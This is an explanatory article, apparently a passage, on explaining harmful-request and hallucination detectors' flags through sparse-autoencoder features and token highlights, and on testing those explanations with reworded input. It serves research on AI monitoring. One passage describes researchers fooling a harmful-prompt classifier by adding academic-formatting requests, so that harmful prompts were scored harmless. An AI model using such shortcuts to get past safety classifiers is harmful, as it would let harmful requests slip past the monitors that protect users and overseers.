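# Explaining a detector's flag with sparse-autoencoder features and highlighted text, and testing the explanation on reworded input

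## What a flag is and what counts as a reason for it

A text detector is a classifier that scores a piece of writing and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Companies and institutions run detectors on chatbot requests, social media posts, language-model answers that may contain false statements, and essays that a machine may have written. A flag often has consequences for someone. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, note that AI-text detectors now vet peer reviews and screen job applications, and that their users often cannot inspect or contest the result.

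Explaining a flag means saying why the detector gave this text this score. One way is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that separates a language model's internal features from one another, and name the features that raised the score. Another is to highlight the words that are evidence for the flag. Either kind of explanation can be convincing but wrong. One useful check is to reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether the reasons stay the same.

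Suppose a chatbot receives the message "The dog next door barks all night. Which foods are poisonous to dogs, and how much would it take?" and a detector flags it as a harmful request. A reviewer might see five named features, ranked by contribution (how much each one raised the detector's score): "poisoning", "asking for an amount", "dogs and other pets", "food ingredients", and "complaints about a neighbour". Or the reviewer might see the message itself, with "poisonous to dogs" and "how much" highlighted. Whether either explanation gives good reasons for the flag depends on how it was produced, even though both look convincing.

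### From words to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The model's layers each add to this list in turn. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the token's starting representation plus the output of every component so far. The value of this total at one token and one layer is an activation, written x below. Some components, the attention modules, carry information from one token position to another, so the activation at "dogs" reflects both that word and what came earlier in the message.

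The simplest detector one can build on activations is a dense probe, a linear classifier with one weight for each number in x. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Somebody then has to choose the threshold. An operator who worries about false alarms can set it so that the detector wrongly flags only a chosen share of innocent texts. Dugan and colleagues, for instance, report how much machine-written text their detectors catch when 5% of human texts trigger a false alarm. Moving the threshold changes which texts are flagged but not their scores, so the explanation needs to account for the score. A text at 0.51 may call for a much more tentative explanation than a text at 0.99, even when both are flagged.

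A list of the numbers in x that raised a dense probe's score most would be exact but nearly useless as an explanation. Individual neurons in a language model tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes many more features than it has dimensions, so features must share dimensions. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because other mechanisms can also produce polysemantic neurons. Whatever the cause, a reviewer can't assess "neuron 1,207 was high" as a reason for a flag.

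### Rewriting an activation as a few features

An SAE replaces the dense list x with a much longer list f that consists almost entirely of zeros. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the two halves of the network as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. For each feature, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds an offset, and passes the result through a function σ that sets most of the entries to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original activation. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature in the model's activation space, and each entry of f determines how much of that direction is added. Terminology varies between papers, and Lieberum and colleagues call the entries "latents" to distinguish them from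 any features the model itself may use.

Training adjusts the weights to make two quantities small at once. In the classic form the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilt x, the second adds up the sizes of the feature activations, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term is the sparsity penalty. One would rather penalise the number of active features directly, but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent needs a slope to follow. The sum of sizes is a stand-in, and it brings problems of its own. An SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser by shrinking every entry of f and lengthening the columns of W_dec to compensate, which is why developers usually hold those columns at length one. Even then, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,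 observe, the penalty pulls every positive activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large.

A two-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Suppose the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder measures how far x points along each, and x = (1.3, 1.6). This activation lies almost exactly along the third direction, but because the directions overlap, the encoder's raw values are 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06. The traditional choice of σ, the ReLU, zeroes only negative values, so it would keep all three features and rebuild something about twice as large as x. An offset of −1.6 removes the two spurious features but also cuts the genuine one from 2.06 to 0.46. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) argues more generally that with a ReLU, screening out false activations means understating the true ones.

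Two rules avoid the trade-off. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the toy case, k = 1 leaves the third feature at its full 2.06. Gao and colleagues drop the sparsity penalty under this rule, since k already limits how many features can be active. The classifier study *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses k = 8 with a dictionary of 6,144 features, so each token activates about one feature in 770. The other rule, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature during training, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. Lieberum and colleagues chose it for their SAEs, which have between roughly 16,000 and one million features each. They penalise the number of active features directly, using an approximate gradient in place of the missing one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs of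 the same type for the newer Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*.

The choice of rule affects how reproducible an explanation is. For a token with a weak activation, such as x = (0.3, 0.1) in the toy dictionary, TopK with k = 1 still reports a feature, at 0.3, because it keeps the largest value however small it is, whereas a threshold of 1.8 reports none. Under either rule, a slight change in the activation can remove a feature from the reviewer's list. TopK can drop a feature because another one grew enough to displace it, even if its own raw value didn't change, while the threshold rule can drop it because its value fell from just above the threshold to just below.

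The list of features also leaves out the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which is the part of the activation that no feature captures. If a detector relies on that part, the list won't show it. The error is tiny in the toy case but can matter a good deal in large models. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in place of those activations. The SAE preserved 98.2% of performance on a common but lenient measure, which compares the resulting damage with the damage from wiping out the activations entirely. On the measure they prefer, the altered GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

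Accuracy alone is not a good reason to use SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss an evaluation on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers on SAE features did not outperform classifiers on raw activations. They find this unsurprising because an SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the original activations. They favor SAEs because the method can find concepts nobody had thought to look for. A reviewer who asks what triggered a flag also doesn't know in advance which concepts to look for.

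### One vector for the whole text

Each token has its own list of feature activations, but the detector needs one score for the whole message. Max pooling combines these lists into one by keeping each feature's highest activation on any token: h_j = max over t of f_j(x_t), where j indexes the features and t the tokens. The example below shows part of the flagged message, with invented numbers.

| Token | "Poisoning" | "Dogs and other pets" | "Asking for an amount" |
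|---|---|---|---|
| foods | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| poisonous | 6.1 | 0 | 0 |
| to | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| dogs | 3.0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| how | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| much | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Maximum | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

The classifier receives the bottom row. Dugan and colleagues do this at four layers of the model, join the four results end to end, and fit a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) to the combined vector.

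Max pooling is crude because it ignores repetition and order. A message that mentions poison once can get the same value as one that mentions it ten times. Longer texts may also get higher values by chance, because they have more tokens on which a feature could peak. The main alternative is to use a single token. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) trains its SAE on only one token of each sentence, on the grounds that the model gathers sentence-level information there as it prepares to classify. That is reasonable, but it gives up the feature's values on the other tokens, which are the easiest way to choose what text to highlight. Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that, in a test on synthetic data, classifiers using max-pooled features were about as accurate as classifiers using raw activations, or perhaps slightly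 more accurate.

The table also shows how a feature becomes a highlight. The "poisoning" feature peaks on "poisonous", so that token is its candidate evidence span. A lower threshold can extend the span to a phrase. When Dugan and colleagues prepare example texts for labelling, they mark every token on which the feature exceeds 10% of the highest value it ever reaches. If that maximum were 8 for "poisoning", the threshold would be 0.8 and the span would grow to "poisonous to dogs".

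The highlighted span is only a candidate reason for the flag. The peak marks where the feature was strongest, but attention carries information between tokens, so the words that caused the peak may be elsewhere. If the message had ended "and how much would finish it off?", a feature for harming animals could well peak on "off", which a reviewer would not accept as evidence. To learn whether a span matters, one has to change or delete it and score the text again.

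Highlights can also come from older attribution methods that don't use an SAE, such as LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, which directly assign each input word an importance for the output. Barez and colleagues consider these methods useful for triage and debugging but warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some have proved insensitive to the model's own parameters. Dugan and colleagues object that a word's importance doesn't explain why the word was important. A highlight on "poisonous" is equally compatible with a detector that has learned something about intent and one that flags every message containing the word.

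### Where the names come from

An SAE's features start out as numbers, and usually a language model names them later. In the basic method, described by Peng and colleagues, the model sees texts on which a feature is high next to texts on which it is low, and is asked what the high ones have in common. In one SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress, a feature that was high on "Doing nothing is the worst thing Congress can do" and on "There is no action whatsoever in this bill" received the label "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". Dugan and colleagues use a more careful version. They sort documents into bins by the feature's peak activation, with an extra bin for documents where it does not activate, and draw ten documents from across the bins. They crop each one to a snippet around the token with the highest activation, put angle brackets around the strongly activated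 tokens, and have Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write a description of at most 20 words. The same model then uses the description to guess the bins of 50 documents, and the label's score is the rank correlation between its guesses and the true bins. Sampling from the whole range guards against a label that fits only the most extreme cases. A good score still does not guarantee that a label can be trusted. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature for the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the much broader explanation "stop" scored well under an earlier scoring scheme.

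### Correct, faithful, plausible, stable

Four questions about a flag are easily confused, though a good answer to one guarantees very little about the others. They are whether the flag is correct, whether the explanation is faithful (it identifies what actually produced the score), whether the explanation is plausible to the person reading it, and whether the explanation is stable when the text is reworded without changing its meaning.

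A different message might read, "Our puppy got into the pantry last night. Which foods are poisonous to dogs, and how much would it take?" A detector might well flag this too, because of "poisoning", "asking for an amount" and "dogs and other pets". That list could be a completely accurate account of what produced the score, and the flag would still be wrong. Faithful explanations are arguably most useful in cases like this, because the reviewer can see that nothing on the list distinguishes a worried owner from an angry neighbour.

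Measuring whether an explanation is faithful requires an experiment. Barez and colleagues define a component's effect as the change in some measure of the model's behaviour after replacing the component's activation with a reference value. Suppose the original message scores 0.91. If setting the "poisoning" feature to zero lowers the score to 0.40, the feature has an effect of 0.51 and belongs at the top of the list. If setting "food ingredients" to zero leaves the score at 0.91, that feature does not belong on the list. Correlating claimed importance with measured effect over many texts gives a faithfulness score for the explanation method as a whole.

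How hard this is to satisfy depends on where the SAE sits. If the detector is a linear classifier on SAE features, as with Dugan and colleagues, the listed features are the terms of the sum, and the remaining doubts are about whether their names are right and what activated them. If someone adds an SAE to an existing detector, the original score may depend partly on the SAE's reconstruction error. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* falls between these cases, training a small classifier on a subset of the SAE's features to imitate the original model's decisions. The explanation then describes the small classifier, and it applies to the original model only to the extent that the two make the same decisions for the same reasons.

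Plausibility is the easiest of the four to achieve. Almost anyone shown the word "poisonous" highlighted in yellow will accept it as the reason for the flag, even when the score came from the message being two short sentences with a question mark at the end. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers in the area pay more attention to whether explanations are understandable than to whether they are faithful, which "rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful". To remedy this, they propose measuring how much better people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it, which is a much stricter test than asking whether the explanation made sense.

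Barez and colleagues use "stability" broadly, to cover retraining with a different random seed and changes of settings as well as paraphrase. For a reviewer with a single text, the sense that matters is stability under rewording. This is a poor proxy for faithfulness. A method that returned the same five features for every text would be perfectly stable, whether or not the detector used those features. And if a detector reacts to the word "poisonous" and much less to "toxic", a faithful explanation has to change when one word replaces the other, because the detector itself is unstable. A stability test should therefore record the detector's score for the reworded text as well as the reasons given for it.

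### Measuring how much two lists share

The usual measure of agreement between two lists is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If we reword the flagged message as "My neighbour's dog never stops barking at night. What foods are toxic for dogs, and what dose would do it?", the top five features might become "poisoning", "asking for an amount", "dogs and other pets", "food ingredients" and "noise at night". Four of these were also in the original top five. "Complaints about a neighbour" is only in the original list and "noise at night" is only in the new one, so there are six different features in all and the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

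That figure sounds worse than "four out of five", and the measure falls quickly. Two lists of five that share three features have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. The measure also doesn't account for the features' rank or the size of their effects. If "poisoning" dropped from first place to fifth and lost most of its effect, the overlap would not change. To measure changes in the size of an effect, Barez and colleagues offer a paraphrase-consistency score, which follows a fixed component across several rewordings. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the effect's variance to its mean square. Effects of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.32 give a score above 0.99, while effects of 0.30, 0.15 and 0 give 0.6.

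An overlap of 0.67 between two top-five feature lists means little without a baseline. SAEs often contain several features for the same or similar concepts, so a near-duplicate can replace a feature in the list and lower the overlap even though the reason for the flag hasn't changed. The overlap can just as easily be too high. *Jumping Ahead* reports that JumpReLU SAEs tend to have more features that activate very frequently, and if such features reach the top five, the lists for two unrelated messages will overlap as well. A sensible baseline is therefore the overlap between the original text and unrelated texts that raised the same flag. Highlighted words need a different comparison, because a rewording may remove the original words, and someone has to decide whether "toxic for dogs" counts as the same evidence as "poisonous to dogs".

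## Harmful-request detectors: dividing the score among features

A reviewer who sees "poisoning" at the top of a list of reasons may well ask how much of the score it accounts for. If the detector is a dense probe and somebody has trained an SAE on the same layer, a few lines of algebra give an answer. With w for the probe's weights and b for a constant, its score before the conversion to a probability is

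s = w·x + b

The SAE describes the same activation as a fixed offset b_dec, plus the direction d_i of each active feature scaled by its activation f_i, plus the reconstruction error ε:

x = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i + ε

Substituting the second line into the first gives

s = (b + w·b_dec) + Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·ε

The term in brackets is a baseline, the same for every text. Each term of the sum is one feature's contribution, which is its activation times its alignment w·d_i. The alignment measures how far the probe's weights point along the feature's direction. The last term, w·ε, is the part of the score that no feature accounts for. The equation holds exactly for any SAE, but a bad SAE leaves more of the score in the last term.

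Suppose a dense probe scores the message about the neighbour's dog at a single token, with a baseline of −1.0 and three active features. The numbers are invented.

| | Activation | Alignment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Poisoning" | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| "Asking for an amount" | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "Dogs and other pets" | 5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.6 |
| Baseline | | | −1.0 |
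| Score | | | 3.0 |

A score of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95. The most active feature is "dogs and other pets", and it lowers the score, perhaps because most people in the training data who mentioned dogs wanted something harmless. A display that ranked features by activation would wrongly list it first among the reasons for the flag. Without the error term the score would be 2.4, so if the operator had set the threshold at 2.5, the named features and the baseline would not be enough to explain the flag.

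Ranking by alignment alone is also a mistake, because a feature can point exactly along the probe's weights and hardly ever activate. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing features for a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They chose 16 features by alignment and another 16 with a procedure that also used the activations to reproduce the probe's score. The two lists shared only three features. Removing the activation-aware set shifted the probe's score by 40%, compared with 16% for the set chosen by alignment. The gap is large, although the 40% is somewhat inflated because the procedure was designed to reproduce the score.

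Tiwari and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the features a probe reads also drive the model's own answers, and found that often they don't. Removing 16 features that ranked high for both alignment and influence on the model's answer changed that answer on 12.1% of statements but shifted the probe's score by only 5%. The contribution formula explains the detector, but it doesn't guarantee what the chatbot would have done with the request.

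### Complications in reading a contribution

A feature's contribution is measured against a hypothetical version of the text in which the feature is off, which is unhelpful for some features. If a feature for "the user wants something" adds 1.2 to the score of every request, it will rank high on every list without distinguishing harmful requests from ordinary ones. One remedy is to subtract each feature's average contribution over ordinary requests and add that average to the baseline. The total score stays the same, but the list then shows how this request differs from ordinary ones.

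The formula also applies to one activation at a time. If the detector averages its score over tokens, one can average the contributions the same way. If it uses the highest-scoring token, the contributions describe only that token. Max pooling the raw activations is worse because the numbers in the pooled vector can come from different tokens, so the vector may not resemble any activation the SAE was trained to reconstruct.

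It is hard to guess the size of the error term from the usual quality measures, because only the part of ε that lies along w affects the probe. In the truth-probe experiment, the SAE's reconstructions had a normalised squared error of 0.21, which is not small, but even a large error doesn't affect the explanation if it is at right angles to w. A small error along w could change whether a borderline input is flagged.

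Two detectors that agree on nearly every text can also have very different reasons. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic-regression probes with different amounts of regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small. Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.0 throughout. The 30 features with the largest weights, however, had a Jaccard overlap with those of the unpenalised probe of 0.62 under a light penalty, 0.43 under a stronger one and 0.07 under the strongest. An operator who retrains a detector with a different setting might therefore show reviewers an almost entirely new set of reasons for the same flags. Each list could still be faithful to its own detector. (Lists ranked by contribution on a particular text might overlap more than these do, since a feature that is off drops out whatever its weight.)

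### Training the detector on features instead

There is a way to get rid of the error term. If the detector never sees x and receives only the pooled feature activations h_i, a logistic regression gives each feature a weight v_i and the score is

s = b + Σ v_i h_i

Each feature's contribution is now its weight times its activation, and the contributions add up to the full score. Some detectors replace each feature's linear effect with a curve, but the score is still the sum of the contributions.

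*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical method for building a harmful-request detector. The method trains the detector on 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts. It divides each feature's activation by its root-mean-square value on the training data, so a feature with a weight of 2 adds 2 to the score when its activation equals that value. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights pushes most of them to zero, which leaves few features as possible reasons for a flag. The method then sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most 5% of a held-out set of benign prompts.

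The information in ε is still present, but the detector can't use it. If ε held evidence of harmful intent, the features' contributions will still sum exactly to the score, but the detector will miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones.

### What this costs in accuracy

Most of the comparisons use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

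An early comparison was fairly encouraging. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an informal Anthropic note from October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They used a small research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and gave the SAEs extra biology text during training. As mentioned earlier, features nearly matched raw activations on machine-written test prompts, but raw activations did slightly better on human-written ones. The human-written prompts are arguably the better guide to practice, because the classifiers were trained on synthetic data and max pooling may have let them fit its quirks. The researchers raise this possibility, noting that pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt as the last token does.

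When Bricken and colleagues translated test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in base64, the feature classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. This fits the theory that a detector built on a few meaningful concepts has less opportunity to learn incidental patterns in its training data, so it should perform better when the data changes.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this theory on harmful intent more broadly and reported in 2025 that it failed. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wording designed to get past a model's refusals. The 3,850 prompts in the unfamiliar test set came from other sources and contained different jailbreaks. The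 researchers also added innocent prompts that look harmful, such as requests to repeat a harmful request in capital letters or list synonyms for its key words.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features classified familiar prompts nearly perfectly but did clearly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones, although the theory predicts they would do better. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

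In a second experiment, the same team traced some of the loss to the SAE's reconstruction error by training a dense probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. AUROC fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the chat-trained SAE. The error therefore contained information about harmful intent, and losing it hurt detection most on text unlike the training data. Bricken and colleagues had already found that adding the error back as an extra input closed the gap wherever features had done worse, and that a classifier given only the error performed about as well as one given the features. They guess that the shrinkage described earlier leaves a remnant of each feature in ε. Whatever the mechanism, an operator who splits a dense probe's score among features can't treat w·ε as noise, and this term probably matters most when a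 request looks unfamiliar.

Smith and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why features transfer badly, without settling on one. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may lack some of the directions that matter. The SAE may also represent incidental patterns as cleanly as relevant ones, in which case sparsity wouldn't make a probe more likely to use the relevant ones.

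*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that scored 0.99 at spotting the phrase "living room" in English text. It scored only 0.64 on French translations of the same prompts, because it doesn't activate on the French phrase at all. A reviewer who saw only the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", couldn't tell that it is restricted to English.

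This was part of the 113-task evaluation that Peng and colleagues discuss, which was designed more carefully than a simple head-to-head comparison. For each dataset, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then applies it to test data. They compared this practitioner's results with and without SAE probes among the options. The practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly, which can happen when validation scores overestimate how well a method will do on test data. SAE probes also gave no average advantage when there were very few training examples, the classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team calls these results "substantially more negative" than the ones they had posted a few months before.

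### A dispute about pooling

These main results used only the last token of each text, which may be unfair to SAEs, since max pooling made Anthropic's feature classifiers competitive. Last-token SAE probes beat last-token dense probes on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues used max pooling for the SAE probes in a test on 60 datasets, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the dense probes a way to use the whole text.

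Kantamneni and colleagues' improved baseline is an attention-pooled probe, which learns two lists of numbers. One determines the weight α_t each token gets, and the other, v, scores the token's activation x_t. The overall score is Σ α_t (x_t·v). They argue that Anthropic's comparison lacked a baseline this strong and max-pooled the raw activations. Max-pooling raw activations works poorly because the individual numbers in x, unlike individual features, usually aren't meaningful enough for their maximum to be informative.

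One can still divide the attention-pooled probe's score among named features by holding the token weights fixed. Feature i then contributes Σ α_t f_i(x_t)(v·d_i), with an error term of the same form as before. But the token weights depend on the activations, so this split doesn't explain why the probe attended to those tokens. An operator who wants the most accurate detector and a list of features can have both, though the list won't fully account for the score.

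The choice of baseline also affects how to read two more favourable studies. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) uses GPT-4o activations and an SAE with about 512,000 features. Given enough training data, max-pooled SAE features beat raw last-token activations at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. For harassment, a classifier using just ten features was competitive, and ten is about as many as a reviewer could be expected to read. But the study does not include an attention-pooled probe as a baseline, and its harassment test set contains only 149 positive examples. Tillman and Mossing also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matches or slightly exceeds their best methods.

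They also tested unfamiliar input, and the SAE probes transferred worse than raw last-token probes in two of four tests. The SAE probes did poorly when moving from English to other languages, where Bricken and colleagues had seen their biggest gain. Anthropic's SAE was trained on extra text from the classifier's subject area and OpenAI's was not, but neither study shows that this caused the different results. It is too early to promise that a feature-based detector will work on translated requests.

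The other favourable study is *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It used the published SAEs for three Gemma 2 models to classify jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic posts. Feature classifiers reached a macro F1 (an average over classes that balances missed cases against false alarms) above 0.8, and often beat both a word-count method and a dense probe on the last token. Middle layers tended to work best.

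Their method also sums each feature's activations over all tokens, then replaces the total with 1 if it exceeds 1 and with 0 otherwise, so a feature's contribution is either its full weight or nothing. The resulting list is very readable, but the method largely ignores repetition, as max pooling does, and its result depends on the text's length. A feature that activates at 0.05 on each of 30 tokens totals 1.5 and counts as fully present, but if it activates at that level on only ten tokens, it totals 0.5 and counts as absent.

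A critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), concludes that these positive and negative results need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in representation, pooling, classifier and baseline all at once. It adds that pooling alone does not separate the two groups of studies, since Kantamneni and colleagues tried both with and without it. That seems right, but SAE features have rarely outperformed dense probes when researchers developed both with equal care, and on harmful intent a nearly perfect dense probe leaves almost no room for improvement.

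### Learning features for a classifier that already exists

Everything above assumes that the operator can train a new detector. Many operators already have one, often a language model fine-tuned for the task, and want to explain its flags. The contribution formula isn't enough for these detectors, because the layers after the SAE don't compute a simple weighted sum. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* proposes a method called ClassifSAE for this situation.

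The first step is to run the existing classifier on a set of sentences and store two things for each: the activation at a single token, as described earlier, and the label the model predicted. Whether the label is correct doesn't matter, since the aim is to explain the model's decisions, mistakes included. The second step trains a TopK SAE on the activations together with a small classifier that sees only a reserved subset of the features. The training loss has three parts:

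L = λ₁ L_SAE + λ₂ L_class + λ₃ L_sparse

L_SAE is the SAE's usual reconstruction loss. L_class measures how badly the small classifier predicts the original model's label, which pushes the features that matter for the decision into the reserved subset and leaves the others to handle the rest of the reconstruction. L_sparse penalizes features that are active on too many sentences. In the researchers' setting, the penalty applies only to activity beyond a tenth of the sentences in a training batch. They added this term because some features were active on a very large share of the data and were strongly correlated with one another.

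For the evaluation, the researchers zero every feature outside the reserved subset, rebuild the activation from what remains, and feed it into the later layers of the original model. They first check how often the predicted label stays the same. Then they remove one feature at a time and count how often the label flips among the sentences where that feature was active. This restriction is sensible because a feature for a rare kind of threat could determine the label whenever it appears and still look negligible when averaged over all texts.

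The table compares ClassifSAE with an ordinary TopK SAE and with HI-Concept, a method whose training explicitly rewards features that change the prediction. The figures are averages over four tasks covering news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. Each method looks for 20 features.

| | ClassifSAE | TopK SAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: label unchanged after reconstruction | 97.7% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
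| BERT: label flips when one active feature is removed | 9.9% | 2.0% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: label unchanged after reconstruction | 96.4% | 88.9% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: label flips when one active feature is removed | 17.6% | 16.0% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: share of sentences on which a feature is active | 10.1% | 41.9% | 61.3% |

HI-Concept preserves the label better, and on most of the seven models tested its features also have larger effects. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that its features are active too often. A feature active on 61% of all sentences is unlikely to correspond to anything a reviewer would recognise as a specific reason. ClassifSAE's features are far more selective, and sentences that share one tend to be closer in meaning. It is also faster, taking 14 minutes on the Llama model and the news task, compared with 84 for HI-Concept. The gain over a plain SAE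 varies by model. On BERT the flip rate is almost five times as high, but on a Mistral model it is slightly lower (11.3% against 11.6%).

A reviewer's main concern is the 3.6% of sentences on which the Llama model changes its answer when the reserved features replace the original activation. On those sentences, the list of features explains a decision that the detector didn't make. An operator can run the check on each flagged text and withhold the explanation if the label changes. The agreement figure also doesn't measure how far the score moved, so a text whose score fell from 0.99 to 0.51 would count as a success.

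### Unknown cues as the reason to use features

If dense probes are usually at least as accurate, the case for SAE features has to rest on their ability to reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for, which is the reason Peng and colleagues give for using them. This ability is little help in detecting harmful requests, where somebody specifies the concept in advance, but finding out what a harmful-request detector has learned requires it.

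There is decent evidence that features help reveal flaws in a detector's training data. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions, so a detector trained on this data could have scored very well by checking for question marks. The researchers removed such formatting differences before running their comparison, and they doubt they would have noticed this one using dense probes alone. They also point out that the cleaning helped the dense probe, so their accuracy figures understate the SAE's benefit.

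Bricken and colleagues also used a suspicious feature to attack their own classifiers. The feature had a strong negative weight and responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics for headers, which were associated with harmless prompts in the synthetic training data. The researchers added each of three formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, and almost all of the 900 altered prompts were classified as harmless. The classifier trained on raw activations made the same mistake, so it had learned the same shortcut, but its weights would not have revealed this. The researchers also looked for weaknesses using the raw activations, but the phrases they found, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", had much less effect.

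That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the search through raw activations examined individual numbers in x, which tend to be uninterpretable. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better method. They ran the complete dense probe over ordinary text and read the passages where it scored highest. An SAE feature for full stops had already led them to a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT essays, where the ChatGPT essays were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The dense probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was most active on punctuation and would have led them to the same flaw. They acknowledge that SAEs have an advantage in principle, since a dense probe gives only one overall score, whereas a sum over features can separate several cues and rank them.

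This advantage matters more for explaining a single flag than for cleaning up a dataset. A reviewer can use the contribution formula to determine, up to the error term, whether a particular request owed its score to "poisoning" or to the absence of a question mark. High-scoring passages show only what the detector responds to in general.

Accuracy tests can also miss improvements in the explanations a reviewer reads. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a change to SAE training that made the most important features much easier to describe. On one model, Pythia-1.4B, a score for how well a feature's label predicts where the feature activates rose from 0.551, barely better than guessing, to 0.732. But average accuracy on four text-classification tasks, using the 20 most informative features, changed by less than one percentage point.

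## A hallucination detector that names features and marks tokens

A hallucination detector often has to compare two texts, while a harmful-request detector can usually work from the message alone. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes its answer from them. A hallucination here is any part of the answer that the documents contradict or don't support, even if it happens to be true. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a detector for such answers that names features and highlights tokens.

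One of their examples is a description of a Mexican restaurant in Santa Barbara, which a model wrote from a table of business data. The data list the Saturday hours as 10:30 to 15:30, but the description gives them as "10:30 AM to 4:00 PM". A good explanation of the flag would identify the error as an unsupported time and highlight "4:00 PM". Ideally it would also point to the Saturday entry in the data, but RAGLens highlights only text in the answer.

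### From an answer to a score

RAGLens runs the instruction, the documents and the answer through a language model, which need not be the one that wrote the answer. It then uses an SAE to encode one layer's activation at each answer token. It doesn't encode the documents' tokens, but attention carries information from them to the answer tokens, so the answer's activations can still reflect a conflict with the documents.

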